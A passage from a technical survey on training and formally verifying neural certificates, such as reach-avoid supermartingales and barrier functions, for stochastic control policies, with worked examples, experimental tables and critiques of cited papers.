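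Neural networks are also hard for solvers because each ReLU unit can be on or off, which doubles the number of cases a solver may have to consider. A network with 64 units has up to 2⁶⁴ (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹) combinations. Other networks are hard because every unit contains exponentials.

Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate (2020), in *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models*, therefore chose networks that suit the solver. They study deterministic systems in continuous time and train the barrier in a CEGIS loop with Z3 or dReal as the checker. Most of their networks use powers of the inputs instead of ReLU, so the network expands to a polynomial. Stacking such layers quickly raises the degree, so they alternate these layers with linear ones. They report that their approach is up to a hundred times faster than an earlier neural method that checked the network only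 at the end of training. FOSSIL, a tool from the same research group, works in a similar way.

### Language models and proof assistants

A language model can also propose candidates, as long as a sound check follows. *BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 100 deterministic systems with one to eight state variables. The model is shown a similar solved system, then proposes a barrier and, where the system needs one, a policy. The framework tests the proposal on 5,000 sample states and, if it finds no violation, passes it to SMT solvers. If either check finds a violation, the framework returns it to the model for another attempt. With Claude Sonnet 4, the framework solved 90 systems, compared with 41 from a single prompt. With the weaker GPT-4o, it solved 46, compared with 17 from a single prompt.

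Where a solver could not handle a function, the framework could replace it with a Taylor approximation. The proof then applies to a slightly different system, unless it also bounds the approximation error.

*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, October 2026) avoids such approximations by adding the proof assistant Lean, which checks every step of a written proof with a small, trusted program. When the SMT solvers don't settle a condition, a language model writes a Lean proof of it and uses Lean's error messages to correct failed attempts.

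One of their examples has two state variables and involves the cosine of one of them. The function x₁² + x₂² must be decreasing everywhere on the unit circle. Z3 and Yices don't support cosines, dReal needs finite limits on the variables, and cvc5 ran out of time. The proof is short, however. Since a cosine is never below −1, the term that contains it never makes the function increase, and the remaining terms make the function decrease at a rate of at least 0.3. The language model's third attempt at a Lean proof succeeded.

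LLM2Cert verified 81 of 105 systems in a new benchmark. To see what Lean added, Cao and colleagues fixed the 81 successful certificates and checked them again with each method alone:

| Method | Polynomial systems | Non-polynomial systems |
|---|---|---|
| SMT solvers only | 41 of 41 | 18 of 40 |
| Lean only | 30 of 41 | 34 of 40 |
| Both | 41 of 41 | 40 of 40 |

SMT solvers alone left 22 certificates unresolved, all for non-polynomial systems. More time would probably not have helped, since raising the limit from 30 to 900 seconds per condition added only one success. Lean took about nine to eleven minutes on average for each system it verified, compared with a few seconds for the solvers. The last row of the table is complete because the experiment included only certificates that the combination had already verified.

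Cao and colleagues also compared LLM2Cert with five older tools on the 51 systems that at least one of the older tools supports. LLM2Cert verified 40. The older tools together verified 19, and 11 of those passed a recheck without tolerances or excluded regions. FOSSIL 2.0 verified eight of the 49 systems it could handle, and five of those passed. Cao and colleagues developed LLM2Cert and used their own benchmark, but the choice of benchmark does not affect whether a proof is valid.

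All the systems in both benchmarks are deterministic, so these results don't show how well language models find certificates for noisy systems. The checking step should also work for noisy systems when the expectation has an exact formula, because the conditions are then inequalities of the same kind. A proposed function would also have to give a useful probability bound, which neither benchmark tests.

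## Training a neural network as a certificate

A neural network can represent many more functions than a low-degree polynomial, and gradient descent can fit it without a convex program or an SMT solver. To train a network as a certificate, we adjust its weights to reduce a loss that measures how badly it violates the certificate's conditions at sampled states. A low loss does not prove that the conditions hold between the samples, so a sound check must follow. Training and checking alternate in a learner-verifier loop, which is CEGIS with a trained network as the candidate. Abate notes that training needs only samples of the dynamics, while the check uses full knowledge of the model.

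### The loss for a reach-avoid supermartingale

Žikelić and colleagues build the first RASM condition, that W is nonnegative, into the network. The last unit of W applies the softplus function log(1 + eᶻ), which is positive for every z. The conditions on the initial states, the unsafe states and the expected decrease become terms of the loss:

- loss = L_init + L_unsafe + L_dec + μ(L_Lip(W) + L_Lip(π))
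- L_init = the largest value of max(W(x) − 1, 0) over x in C_init
- L_unsafe = the largest value of max(1/(1 − p) − W(x), 0) over x in C_unsafe
- L_dec = the average over x in C_dec of max((1/n) Σᵢ W(f(x, π(x), ωᵢ)) − W(x) + τK, 0)
- L_Lip(g) = max(L_g − ρ, 0), where g is either network

C_init, C_unsafe and C_dec are finite sets of sample states. They begin as the points of a grid that lie in X₀, in U and outside T, respectively. Each of the first three terms is zero if W meets the corresponding condition at every state in that term's set.

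L_dec replaces the expectation with an average over n random noise values ω₁, …, ωₙ because the expected output of a network has no general formula. This estimate is sufficient for training, but verification requires a guaranteed bound on the expectation.

Here τ is the grid spacing, and K = L_W(L_f(L_π + 1) + 1), where L_W, L_f and L_π are Lipschitz constants of the certificate, the dynamics and the policy. The expected decrease at a state differs by at most τK from the expected decrease at any grid point within τ of it. The loss therefore penalizes sample states where the expected decrease is less than τK, which leaves a margin for the states in between.

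The last term, with weight μ, penalises any network whose Lipschitz constant exceeds a tolerated value ρ. It bounds the constant by taking the largest total absolute weight leaving any unit in each layer and multiplying these totals together. A smaller constant reduces K, so a coarser grid is enough.

This penalty conflicts with L_unsafe. If the initial and unsafe states are a distance d apart, W must rise from 1 to 1/(1 − p) over that distance, so L_W is at least p/((1 − p)d). At an initial state outside the target, W is at most 1 and can fall by at most 1, so τK must be below 1. Raising p from 90% to 99% makes the smallest possible L_W eleven times larger. The grid may then have to be eleven times finer, with 121 times as many points for a system with two state variables. Training the logarithm of W instead can reduce the refinement needed.

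As an example, suppose the next state is 0.5x + 0.1 or 0.5x − 0.1 with equal probability. The loop starts within 0.5 of zero, the target is to come within 0.3, and a distance of 1 or more is unsafe. For p = 75%, W must be at least 4 at unsafe states. Suppose training first gives W(x) = 2|x|. This is at most 1 at the start, and outside the target its expected value falls from 2|x| to |x|. But it is only 2 at x = 1, so L_unsafe is 2. Further training can steepen W near the unsafe states. The function

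W(x) = 2|x| + 4 max(|x| − 0.5, 0)

meets all the conditions.

### The learner-verifier loop

The full procedure of Žikelić and colleagues is:

```
train π by reinforcement learning
lay a grid of spacing τ over the state space
C_init, C_unsafe, C_dec ← grid points in X₀, in U, outside T
train W on the loss
repeat until time runs out:
    compute K from the current π and W
    if the expected decrease is too small at some grid point:
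        add that point to C_dec
    else if W might exceed 1 in a cell that touches X₀:
        add the cell's corners in X₀ to C_init
    else if W might be below 1/(1 − p) in a cell that touches U:
        add the cell's corners in U to C_unsafe
    else:
        return π and W, with guarantee p
    train W and π on the loss
    refine the grid
return "unknown"
```

The loop stops when the check succeeds, whatever the loss is. A valid certificate can have a positive loss because the sampled average in L_dec may exceed the true expectation. L_dec also penalizes W for not decreasing at states where it is above 1/(1 − p), although the RASM conditions don't require a decrease there.

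### Fixed policies, repair and joint training

There are three ways to use the loop. The first keeps the policy fixed and trains only W. If this succeeds, the guarantee applies to the policy the engineers have already trained and tested.

The second way is to repair an existing policy by letting the loop adjust the policy's weights along with those of W. L_dec depends on the action π(x), so gradient descent changes the action to lower W at the next state. This requires the derivative of the dynamics with respect to the action.

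The third way is to train both networks from scratch, though Žikelić and colleagues begin with a short run of PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, because training two networks together can be unstable. PPO's reward is 1 in the target set and −1 in the unsafe set.

Repair and joint training change the original policy, so tests of that policy don't carry over to the certified one. The loss has no term for reward, so the certified policy may, for example, be slower or use more energy.

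### Experiments on stability and reach-avoid tasks

*Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2021) used the loop with fixed policies to prove stability, meaning that from every state the system settles in a small region around its equilibrium with probability 1. The paper assumed that the system never leaves this region once inside, so a ranking supermartingale was enough. The network has no softplus unit. Because the state space is bounded, adding a constant to W afterwards can make it nonnegative instead.

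The experiments used a linear system with limited actions and an inverted pendulum with noise in both its angle and its velocity. Each policy had two hidden layers of 128 ReLU units, and each certificate had one such layer. The loop proved that each system goes from any state of size up to 0.5 to one of size 0.2 or less, where size is the sum of the absolute values of the state's two variables. This took 559 seconds and four rounds for the linear system, and 176 seconds and two rounds for the pendulum.

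These policies were easier to certify than typical ones because Lechner and colleagues had penalised large Lipschitz constants when training them. Their printed loss for W penalises constants below the threshold instead of above it, presumably a misprint. They outlined joint training but did not test it.

Žikelić and colleagues overtook this work in 2022, since a RASM can also handle unsafe states and probabilities below 1. They added a collision-avoidance task with two obstacles and gave both networks two hidden layers of 128 units. Each run had a limit of three hours. The table shows the highest probability that they certified after 100 iterations of PPO and after only 20:

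| System | Joint training after 100 | W only after 20 | Joint training after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 93.3% | failed | 96.7% |
| Inverted pendulum | 92.1% | failed | failed |
| Collision avoidance | 90.4% | failed | 80.9% |

The loop succeeded only in runs where the policy could change. With the policy fixed after 20 iterations, it failed on all three systems. A failed search doesn't show that these policies are unsafe, though Žikelić and colleagues describe them that way. The pendulum results suggest that joint training needs a reasonable policy to start from. The linear system got a higher bound after 20 iterations than after 100, so the figures probably depend partly on chance variation between runs.

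Training for both requirements at once worked better than a simpler method, which trains a ranking supermartingale without considering the unsafe states and then calculates a probability from its lowest value in those states. The simpler method certified probabilities of 83.4% for the linear system and 47.9% for the pendulum, and failed on collision avoidance.

### Splitting a task into subtasks

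A single RASM is hard to train when the route to the target is long. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) show this in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* with an agent that has to cross a three-by-three block of rooms without touching a wall, while noise disturbs every step. A policy they trained with PPO for the whole trip sometimes hit a wall, and the 2022 loop could not certify any policy for the trip.

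Their compositional method represents the task as a graph. Each node is a region, such as the centre of a room, and each edge is a reach-avoid task from one region to another. The specification can join reach-avoid tasks with "then" and "or". The graph has no cycles, so the method can work through the nodes in order from the start. For each edge, it runs the loop with different values of p and keeps the highest that succeeds. If the guaranteed probability of reaching a node is already below the required probability, the method skips all edges from that node, because further steps can only lower the guarantee.

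The combined policy switches to the next network when the agent reaches the region where the current subtask ends. Each certificate covers every state in the region where the previous subtask ends, so its guarantee holds wherever in that region the agent arrives. The guarantee for a path is therefore the product of the guarantees for its edges.

With a limit of four hours per subtask, the method certified a route made of three subtasks. Their bounds were 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%, which multiply to about 33% for the whole trip. The method could not certify the simplest route, through the bottom-right room, so trying many edges worked better than choosing the obvious route by hand.

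A 33% guarantee is weak. The plotted runs of the certified policies never touch a wall, so the true probability may be much higher. Multiplying the subtask probabilities also makes strong guarantees harder to prove. A 99% guarantee over three subtasks requires about 99.7% on each, which raises the value that W must reach at unsafe states from 100 to about 300.

Žikelić and colleagues also derive a tighter bound from the same function. Suppose the expected value of W falls by a constant factor at each step, so that E[W(next state)] ≤ αW(x) with α < 1, and let c be the lowest value of W on the unsafe set. If no step is longer than Δ, then W changes by at most L_WΔ per step, so a run needs at least m = ⌊(c − 1)/(L_WΔ)⌋ steps to become unsafe. The process W(xₜ)/αᵗ is still a supermartingale until the run ends, and it must reach c/αᵐ if the run becomes unsafe. By Ville's inequality, the failure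 probability is at most αᵐ/c instead of 1/c.

The paper illustrates this with α = 0.99 and L_WΔ = 0.5, and reports that c = 100 then proves 99.87% instead of 99%. These numbers are inconsistent, because where W is 100 it must fall by 1%, or 1 per step, but it can change by at most 0.5. The same reasoning shows that m is always less than 1/(1 − α), so for α close to 1, αᵐ cannot be much below 0.37. The new bound therefore reduces the failure limit by a factor of at most about 2.7, and proving 99.9% requires c to be about 370, not 100 as the paper suggests.

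The compositional method covers only tasks that a finite sequence of reach-avoid steps can complete, so it can't express the patrol robot's task, which never ends. The Streett supermartingales of 2024 and the quantitative certificates of 2025 cover all of linear temporal logic, including tasks like this one.

### When the loop does not converge

If time runs out, the loop returns "unknown". This result doesn't show whether the policy is bad, the network is too small, or the check is too coarse. The example with next state 0.5x ± 0.1 and p = 75% can illustrate all three cases.

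First, suppose the policy does nothing, so the next state is x + 0.1 or x − 0.1. From 0.5, the target is two steps away and the unsafe set is five steps away, so the loop reaches the target first with probability 5/7, about 71%. No certificate for 75% exists, so training W for longer cannot help.

The original policy always reaches the target within two steps, but W cannot certify this if it has one hidden layer with a single ReLU unit. The value of such a network can only rise or only fall as x increases, so it can't be at least 4 at both −1 and 1 and also at most 1 in between.

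If the grid is too coarse, the check can reject a valid certificate, such as W(x) = 2|x| + 4 max(|x| − 0.5, 0). The Lipschitz constant of W is 6 and the closed loop halves distances between states, so K is 6 × 1.5 = 9. With a grid spacing of 0.05, the check requires an expected decrease of more than 0.45. Where |x| is between 0.3 and 0.5, the expected decrease equals |x|, so the check rejects grid points with |x| between 0.3 and 0.45. W satisfies every condition at these points, but the training loop still trains on them as counterexamples. With a spacing of 0.02, the required decrease falls to 0.18 and the check accepts W.

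Further tests can narrow down the cause. If simulated runs often fail, the policy is probably the problem. If W decreases at the rejected states, but by less than τK, a finer grid or a smaller Lipschitz constant may be enough. If W increases there, a larger network or more training might help, but the policy could also be the cause.

To prove that the policy is at fault, we need an upper bound on its probability of staying safe. Suppose a function H takes values between 0 and 1 and satisfies

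H(x) ≤ α E[H(next state)] for every x outside U, with α < 1

The loop then enters U with probability at least H(x₀). The quantity αᵗH(xₜ), stopped when the loop enters U, does not fall in expectation. After N steps it is at most αᴺ in runs that are still safe and at most 1 in the others. So H(x₀) is at most αᴺ plus the probability of entering U within N steps, and αᴺ tends to zero as N grows. If H(x₀) is greater than 1 − p, the policy does not meet its safety specification.

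In *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems*, Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2024) train neural certificates for lower and upper bounds on the probability of staying safe. For a given neural controller, they first try to prove safety with probability 1. If that fails, they compute the two bounds. If the required probability is above the upper bound, the controller is inadequate. If it lies between the bounds, the cause of the failure is still unknown.

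## Checking a neural certificate over every state

The learner-verifier loop can stop only when W satisfies the RASM conditions at every state. There are infinitely many states, and SMT solvers can't handle large networks. The usual check instead tests finitely many states and requires the conditions to hold at each with a margin large enough to cover the states in between.

### The grid check

The verifier divides the state space into boxes, called cells, and evaluates the policy and the dynamics at the centre x̃ of each cell. Every state in a cell must be within a distance τ, the mesh size, of the centre, measured as the sum of the absolute differences in the state variables. With d state variables, a cell can extend τ/d from its centre along each of them.

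Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, start from this version of the check:

- W ≤ 1 throughout every cell that touches X₀.
- W ≥ 1/(1 − p) throughout every cell that touches U.
- E[W(f(x̃, π(x̃), ω))] < W_low − τK for every cell that contains states outside T and has W_low < 1/(1 − p).

Here W_low is a lower bound on W over the cell, and K = L_W L_f (L_π + 1), with the same Lipschitz constants as in the previous section.

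To see why this covers every state, take any state x and the centre x̃ of its cell. The states differ by at most τ, so the actions differ by at most L_π τ. For the same noise, the next states differ by at most L_f(τ + L_π τ), and the values of W there differ by at most L_W times that, which is τK. This holds for every value of the noise, so it also holds on average:

E[W(next state from x)] ≤ E[W(next state from x̃)] + τK < W_low ≤ W(x)

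There are finitely many cells, so the smallest gap among them is a positive ε that works at every state.

The bounds on W over a cell come from interval bound propagation (IBP). IBP starts with the range of each state variable in the cell and computes a range for every unit, layer by layer. For example, if x₁ and x₂ both lie between 0 and 1, a ReLU unit that receives 2x₁ − x₂ has an input between −1 and 2 and an output between 0 and 2. The final range contains every value W takes in the cell but may be wider than necessary.

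The older check by Žikelić and colleagues also used the Lipschitz constant of W for the right-hand side, so its margin was τ(K + L_W). In the previous section's example, the next state is 0.5x ± 0.1 and W(x) = 2|x| + 4 max(|x| − 0.5, 0). With τ = 0.05, the older margin is 0.45, and the check rejects grid points near the target. The newer margin is 0.05 × 6 × 0.5 = 0.15. Near the target, the expected next value is |x̃| and W_low is 2(|x̃| − 0.05), so the decrease condition holds whenever |x̃| exceeds 0.25. Every cell that extends outside the target meets this condition, so W passes the decrease check on the same grid.

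The other two conditions also need some slack. This W equals 1 at the edge of the initial set, so a cell that extends past the edge fails the initial condition. Badings and colleagues add small constants to the training loss so that a loss of zero implies strict inequalities at the sampled states.

The grid covers only a bounded region, and the proof assumes that the closed-loop system never leaves it. If the system can leave, the proof has to count every state outside the region as unsafe.

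### Bounding the expectation

The verifier also needs a guaranteed upper bound on the expectation in the decrease condition. Badings and colleagues obtain one by dividing the range of the noise into cells as well. For each noise cell C, IBP gives an upper bound on W at the next state, and the expectation is at most

Σ P(ω in C) × (upper bound on W at the next state for ω in C)

where the sum runs over all noise cells. Suppose the next state is 0.5x + 0.1ω, with ω uniform between −1 and 1, and W(x) = 2|x|. From x̃ = 0.4, the next value of W is 0.4 + 0.2ω, so its expectation is 0.4. With four equal noise cells, the upper bounds are 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, which average 0.45. With 40 cells, the average is 0.405.

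Finitely many bounded cells can cover the noise only if its range is bounded. For normally distributed noise, one could cap W at 1/(1 − p), which keeps it a valid RASM, and use that cap as the bound on W in the tails. With p = 99.9999%, the cap is a million. Noise beyond six standard deviations has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁹, so it would add about 0.002 to the bound on the expected value of W.

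### Why high probabilities need fine grids

The previous section showed that L_W must be at least p/((1 − p)D) and that τK must be below 1 if any initial state lies outside the target. Here D is the smallest distance between the initial and unsafe sets. For p = 0.999999 and D = 1, L_W must be at least 999,999. Then τ must be about one millionth, even if the closed loop never increases the distance between two states. With two state variables, a square initial set with sides of length 0.1 would need about ten billion cells.

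### Logarithmic certificates

To avoid such large values, Badings and colleagues train a network w to represent the logarithm of W. They call w a logarithmic RASM, or logRASM, if it satisfies these conditions:

- w(x) ≤ 0 for every x in X₀.
- w(x) ≥ ln(1/(1 − p)) for every x in U.
- For some ε > 0, ln E[exp(w(next state))] ≤ w(x) − ε at every x outside T where w(x) < ln(1/(1 − p)).

For p = 0.999999, w only has to rise from 0 to about 13.8. With D = 1, the smallest possible Lipschitz constant falls from 999,999 to 13.8.

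If w satisfies the conditions, then W = exp(w) is a RASM. The bounds on X₀ and U follow directly. The decrease condition gives E[W(next state)] ≤ e^(−ε)W(x), so W falls in expectation by at least a fixed proportion. On a closed and bounded state space, W has a positive minimum, so the expected fall is also at least a fixed amount.

There is a price, because it isn't enough for w to fall on average. The exponential function curves upwards, so Jensen's inequality gives E[exp(w)] ≥ exp(E[w]). Taking logarithms of both sides,

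ln E[exp(w(next state))] ≥ E[w(next state)]

The left side has to be small, so the condition is harder to satisfy than one that only requires w to fall on average. Suppose w rises by 2 or falls by 4, with equal probability. It falls by 1 on average, but the logarithm of the average of e² and e⁻⁴ is about 1.31, so the condition fails. For small fluctuations, the condition requires w to fall further on average, by about half its variance. Badings and colleagues write that Jensen's inequality makes the condition easier to satisfy. This must be a slip, because in the next sentence they describe the effect as a disadvantage that the smaller threshold outweighs.

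However, the condition is no stricter than the original one for W. Wherever a positive RASM is below 1/(1 − p), a decrease of ε is at least a fraction ε(1 − p) of the RASM's value, so the logarithm of the RASM satisfies the logRASM conditions.

The grid check for w requires

ln E[exp(w(f(x̃, π(x̃), ω)))] < w_low − τK

where K now contains the Lipschitz constant of w. Moving from the centre to another state in the cell raises w at the next state by at most τK, whatever the noise. This multiplies the expected exponential by at most e^(τK), and the logarithm turns that factor back into τK, which the margin covers.

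Checking exp(w) directly with its own Lipschitz constant would be much stricter, because that constant can be 1/(1 − p) times larger. In an example from the paper, with p = 99.99%, K = 20, τ = 0.001 and w_low = 5, W is at least 148.4 throughout the cell. The logarithmic check requires the expected next value of W from the centre to be below 145.5. The direct check would require it to be below −51.6, which is impossible because W is positive. The direct check would need a mesh about 68 times finer to allow 145.5.

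### Tighter Lipschitz constants

K also depends on how tightly one can bound the Lipschitz constants of the two networks. Computing them exactly is intractable for large networks. The usual bound multiplies together the largest weight total of any unit in each layer. This bound is often too high because the units with these totals may have little influence on one another.

Badings and colleagues illustrate a better bound with a small network. Its two hidden ReLU units receive 4x₁ − x₂ and −x₁ + x₂, and its output is the first unit's value plus twice the second's. The usual bound is (4 + 1) × 2 = 10. Their method weights each unit by how strongly it can affect the output, which is equivalent to multiplying the absolute weights along each path from an input to the output and adding the products for each input. The sums are 4 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 6 for x₁ and 1 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 3 for x₂, so the bound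 is 6, the larger of the two.

Writing ReLU(z) as half of z plus half of |z| tightens the Lipschitz bound further, because positive and negative weights can cancel in the linear half. Without the ReLUs, the example network would compute 2x₁ + x₂, which has a Lipschitz constant of 2. Averaging this with 6, the bound for the |z| half, gives a bound of 4. This bound is exact because the output is 4x₁ − x₂ wherever only the first unit is on.

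On the trained networks, this calculation took 0.2 seconds. LipBaB is an algorithm that keeps improving its bound. Its first bound was 40% larger on average, and it usually took over 100 seconds to find a better one.

One can also use separate Lipschitz constants, L_f,x and L_f,a, for the effects of the state and the action on the dynamics. Then L_f,x + L_f,a L_π can replace L_f(L_π + 1) in K. In the collision-avoidance task, L_f,x is 3 and L_f,a is 0.2, so for a policy with L_π = 5 the factor falls from 18 to 4.

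### Refining the grid locally

When a cell fails the check, the verifier first tests the condition at the cell's centre without the margin. If the condition fails there too, w is not a certificate, and the verifier returns the failed points to the learner as counterexamples. If only the margin caused the failure, the verifier splits only that cell and checks the pieces.

Badings and colleagues choose the cell size from the size of the violation. If the left side of the decrease condition is 0.1 below w at the centre and K = 20, a mesh below 0.1/20 = 0.005 should be enough for a cell around that point. They multiply this by 0.8, giving 0.004, because neighbouring points may need a finer mesh. They stop refining as soon as they find a real counterexample, since w then has to change anyway.

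### Experiments with logarithmic certificates

Badings and colleagues compared four versions of the loop: with both the logarithm and the tighter Lipschitz bounds, with each alone, and with neither. The last version is their own implementation of the method by Žikelić and colleagues. The policy and the certificate each had three hidden layers of 128 units, and the noise was bounded in every task. They ran each version from ten random seeds with a limit of 30 minutes per run, and counted a version as successful if at least eight runs finished.

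The table shows the highest probability each version certified and its average run time. "Failed" means the version did not certify even a probability of 80%.

| System (state variables) | Both | Logarithm only | Lipschitz bounds only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system (2) | 99.9999%, 42 s | 99.9999%, 51 s | 99.99%, 545 s | 99.9%, 699 s |
| Linear system, harder layout (2) | 99.9999%, 175 s | 99%, 668 s | failed | failed |
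| Inverted pendulum (2) | 99.9999%, 137 s | 99.9999%, 218 s | 90%, 191 s | 80%, 721 s |
| Collision avoidance (2) | 99.9999%, 137 s | 99.9999%, 227 s | 99%, 391 s | 80%, 252 s |
| Triple integrator (3) | 99.9999%, 454 s | 99.9999%, 1,197 s | 90%, 1,208 s | failed at 90% |
| Planar robot (3) | 99.99%, 400 s | failed | failed | failed |

The logarithm made the larger difference on most tasks. It also made the run time almost independent of p for the basic linear system, where a run took 47 seconds at p = 80% and 42 seconds at p = 99.9999%. The tighter Lipschitz bounds mattered most in the harder layout, where unsafe strips lie between the start and the target, and for the planar robot, which only the full method could certify.

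The version with neither improvement may be somewhat weaker than the original method on the pendulum and collision avoidance tasks, where Žikelić and colleagues certified over 90%, though with a longer time limit. Any such weakness does not change the comparison much, because the new method reduces the permitted failure probability from several per cent to one in a million.

The method came close to its limit on a drone model with four state variables. It certified 99.99% within 90 minutes, but only for five of the ten seeds, which would count as a failure by the standard used for the other tasks.

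These runs adjust the policy during training. To test how much the starting policy matters, Badings and colleagues also started from policies trained with four other reinforcement-learning algorithms, without any penalty on Lipschitz constants. Most runs still reached 99.9999%, but neither of the two loss settings worked for every task. One failed on several pendulum policies, and the other on some policies trained for a million steps.

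### Linear bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) ignores that different units depend on the same state. Suppose a network computes |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1. IBP finds that each unit lies between 0 and 1, so it bounds the output between 0 and 2. But at most one of the units is nonzero for any x, so the output never exceeds 1.

Linear bound propagation tracks this dependence by bounding each unit between two linear functions of the state. On this interval, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. The x terms cancel in the sum, so its upper bound is 1. ReLU(x) is also at least x/2 and ReLU(−x) is at least −x/2, so the lower bound of the sum is 0. These bounds give the exact range, from 0 to 1.

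The decrease condition benefits in the same way because it compares two values of W that depend on the same state. In the example with next state 0.5x ± 0.1, consider the cell from 0.3 to 0.5, where W is 2x and its expected next value is x:

- The grid check has τ = 0.1 and K = 3. It rejects the cell, because the expected next value from the centre is 0.4 and must be below 0.6 − 0.3.
- Separate interval bounds show that the expected next value is at most 0.5 and W is at least 0.6, which proves a decrease of 0.1.
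- Linear bounds subtract 2x from x before inserting the limits of the cell, which proves a decrease of 0.3.

The linear method requires more computation per cell than the grid check. It also needs linear bounds on the dynamics, including any sines or products, while the grid check needs only a Lipschitz constant. Badings and colleagues did not test a version without the Lipschitz margin, noting that it would require piecewise linear bounds on the dynamics. Mazouz and colleagues had already used such bounds with sum-of-squares and piecewise-constant barriers. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) applies the linear method to control barrier functions.

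### Continuous time

In continuous time, the generator (the expected rate of change of W) replaces the expected value of W after one step. The verifier no longer needs to divide the noise into cells, but it also has to bound the first and second derivatives of W, which appear in the generator.

In *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2025) present what they describe as the first method of this kind with formal guarantees. They use smooth units such as tanh and softplus so both derivatives exist. They use the chain rule to write the derivatives in terms of the network's weights and the slopes of its units, then use IBP to bound these expressions over each cell. The bounds hold for the whole cell, so the method doesn't need a Lipschitz margin.

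The bounds on the generator are much looser than those on W because the generator multiplies quantities known only as ranges. For dx = −x dt and W(x) = x², the generator is −x × 2x, which is never positive. But on the cell from −0.1 to 0.1, multiplying the two ranges gives an upper bound of 0.02, which is too loose to show this. When a cell fails in this way, the verifier halves it along every dimension and checks the smaller cells, up to a fixed number of rounds.

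Neustroev and colleagues keep the policy fixed and train only the certificate, W. To prove that the loop reaches its target safely with probability 90%, W must be at least ten times as large on the unsafe set as on the initial set. They train for a ratio of 40, which leaves slack for the verifier. They tested a pendulum with a neural policy and a two-dimensional geometric Brownian motion, a process whose noise grows in proportion to its state. For the pendulum, the initial grid had 160,000 cells, each check took about 15 seconds, and training needed about three checks on average. For the Brownian motion, the initial grid had 40,000 cells, each check took about 21 seconds, and training needed about eleven checks on average.

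One of the two problems with the paper's proofs is that the printed rule tests too few cells. The decrease condition has to hold wherever W lies between two levels, but the rule tests only cells where both bounds on W lie between them, so it skips cells where W crosses a level. Testing every cell where the range of W overlaps the interval between the levels would fix this.

The other problem is the claim that, with probability at least 90%, the loop eventually stays in the target forever. This can't be true for the pendulum, because constant-strength noise eventually pushes it out of any bounded set. The proof applies a version of Ville's inequality after W has fallen to a low level, but W may rise in expectation below that level, so the loop can have infinitely many chances to leave. The paper assumes that the noise vanishes at the equilibrium, which is true of the Brownian motion but not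 of the pendulum. The guarantee of reaching the target safely does not depend on this step of the proof.

*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) includes the bounds in the training loss for continuous-time certificates. If the bounds satisfy the conditions on cells that cover the whole region, the network does too. Including the bounds in the loss also steers training toward networks that are easy to bound. The method scaled better than earlier ones but reached its practical limit at around five state variables.

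### Growth with dimension

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables, d. For a region with sides of length 1 and a uniform mesh of τ = 0.001, two state variables require a million cells, three require 3.4 billion and four require 16 trillion. The number of cells along each dimension also increases, from 1,000 with two variables to 2,000 with four, because a cell may extend only τ/d from its centre in each dimension.

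Dividing the noise into intervals multiplies the work again. With two noise variables and ten intervals for each, the verifier must bound W at the next state 100 times for every grid point. According to *Training with Hard Constraints*, this partitioning is why existing discrete-time methods are still mostly limited to low-dimensional systems.

Local refinement avoids a fine mesh where the certificate has slack, and tighter bounds allow larger cells. The verifier can also check cells in parallel on a graphics processor and discard each one after it passes, without storing the transition probabilities that a finite abstraction needs. These savings can make one or two more dimensions feasible, but the number of cells still grows exponentially with dimension.

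### Rounding errors

The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but graphics processors often use 32-bit numbers with about seven significant digits. A computed upper bound can therefore be slightly below the true maximum. For a unit that adds 128 terms, the standard worst-case rounding error is about 8 × 10⁻⁶ times the sum of the terms' absolute values, and later layers can amplify this error. If a condition passes the check by less than the accumulated error, the check does not prove that the condition holds.

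Logarithms help here too. Near one million, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 0.0625 apart, but near 13.8 they are only about 10⁻⁶ apart.

To keep the proof sound, the verifier can round every lower bound down and every upper bound up throughout the calculation, or it can bound the total rounding error and add that bound to the margin τK.

The deployed policy also runs in finite precision, so its actions differ slightly from those of the network in the proof. If each action is off by at most e, the next value of w changes by at most L_w L_f,a e, where L_w is the Lipschitz constant of w. One can also add this bound to the margin. For the pendulum of Badings and colleagues, L_f,a is 8.4, so with L_w = 20 and e = 10⁻⁵ the extra margin is about 0.0017.

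## Value functions as certificates

Reinforcement learning algorithms such as PPO already train a neural network to estimate a value function V, which they use to improve the policy. V gives the expected sum of the rewards that the policy collects from each state, with a reward t steps ahead weighted by γᵗ for a discount factor γ below 1. If this network, or a simple transformation of it, met the conditions for a certificate W, finding W would take almost no extra work. Whether it can meet them depends on the reward and the discount factor.

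### The failure probability as a certificate

Suppose the reward is 1 when the loop enters the unsafe set U, the run ends there, and there is no discounting. V(x) is then the probability that the loop ever enters U from x, and it satisfies

- V(x) = 1 for every x in U.
- V(x) = E[V(f(x, π(x), ω))] for every x outside U.

The second line is the Bellman equation for this reward. The probability of failing from x is the average of the probabilities of failing from the possible next states. V is also nonnegative, so it is a stochastic barrier function with β = 0 that meets the expected-decrease condition with equality.

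*Sufficient and Necessary Barrier-like Conditions for Safety and Reach-avoid Verification* (Xue, 2024) proves that no barrier with β = 0 gives a tighter bound than the value function V. This also follows from Ville's inequality, which implies that any such barrier W satisfies W(x) ≥ V(x) at every state x. A certificate for safety with probability p therefore exists exactly when the true probability of safety is at least p.

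The Bellman equation can have solutions other than the true failure probability. Every nonnegative solution is at least as large as that probability, so it still gives a valid bound for a safety proof. The bound may be useless, however, as with the constant 1, which solves the equation for every system.

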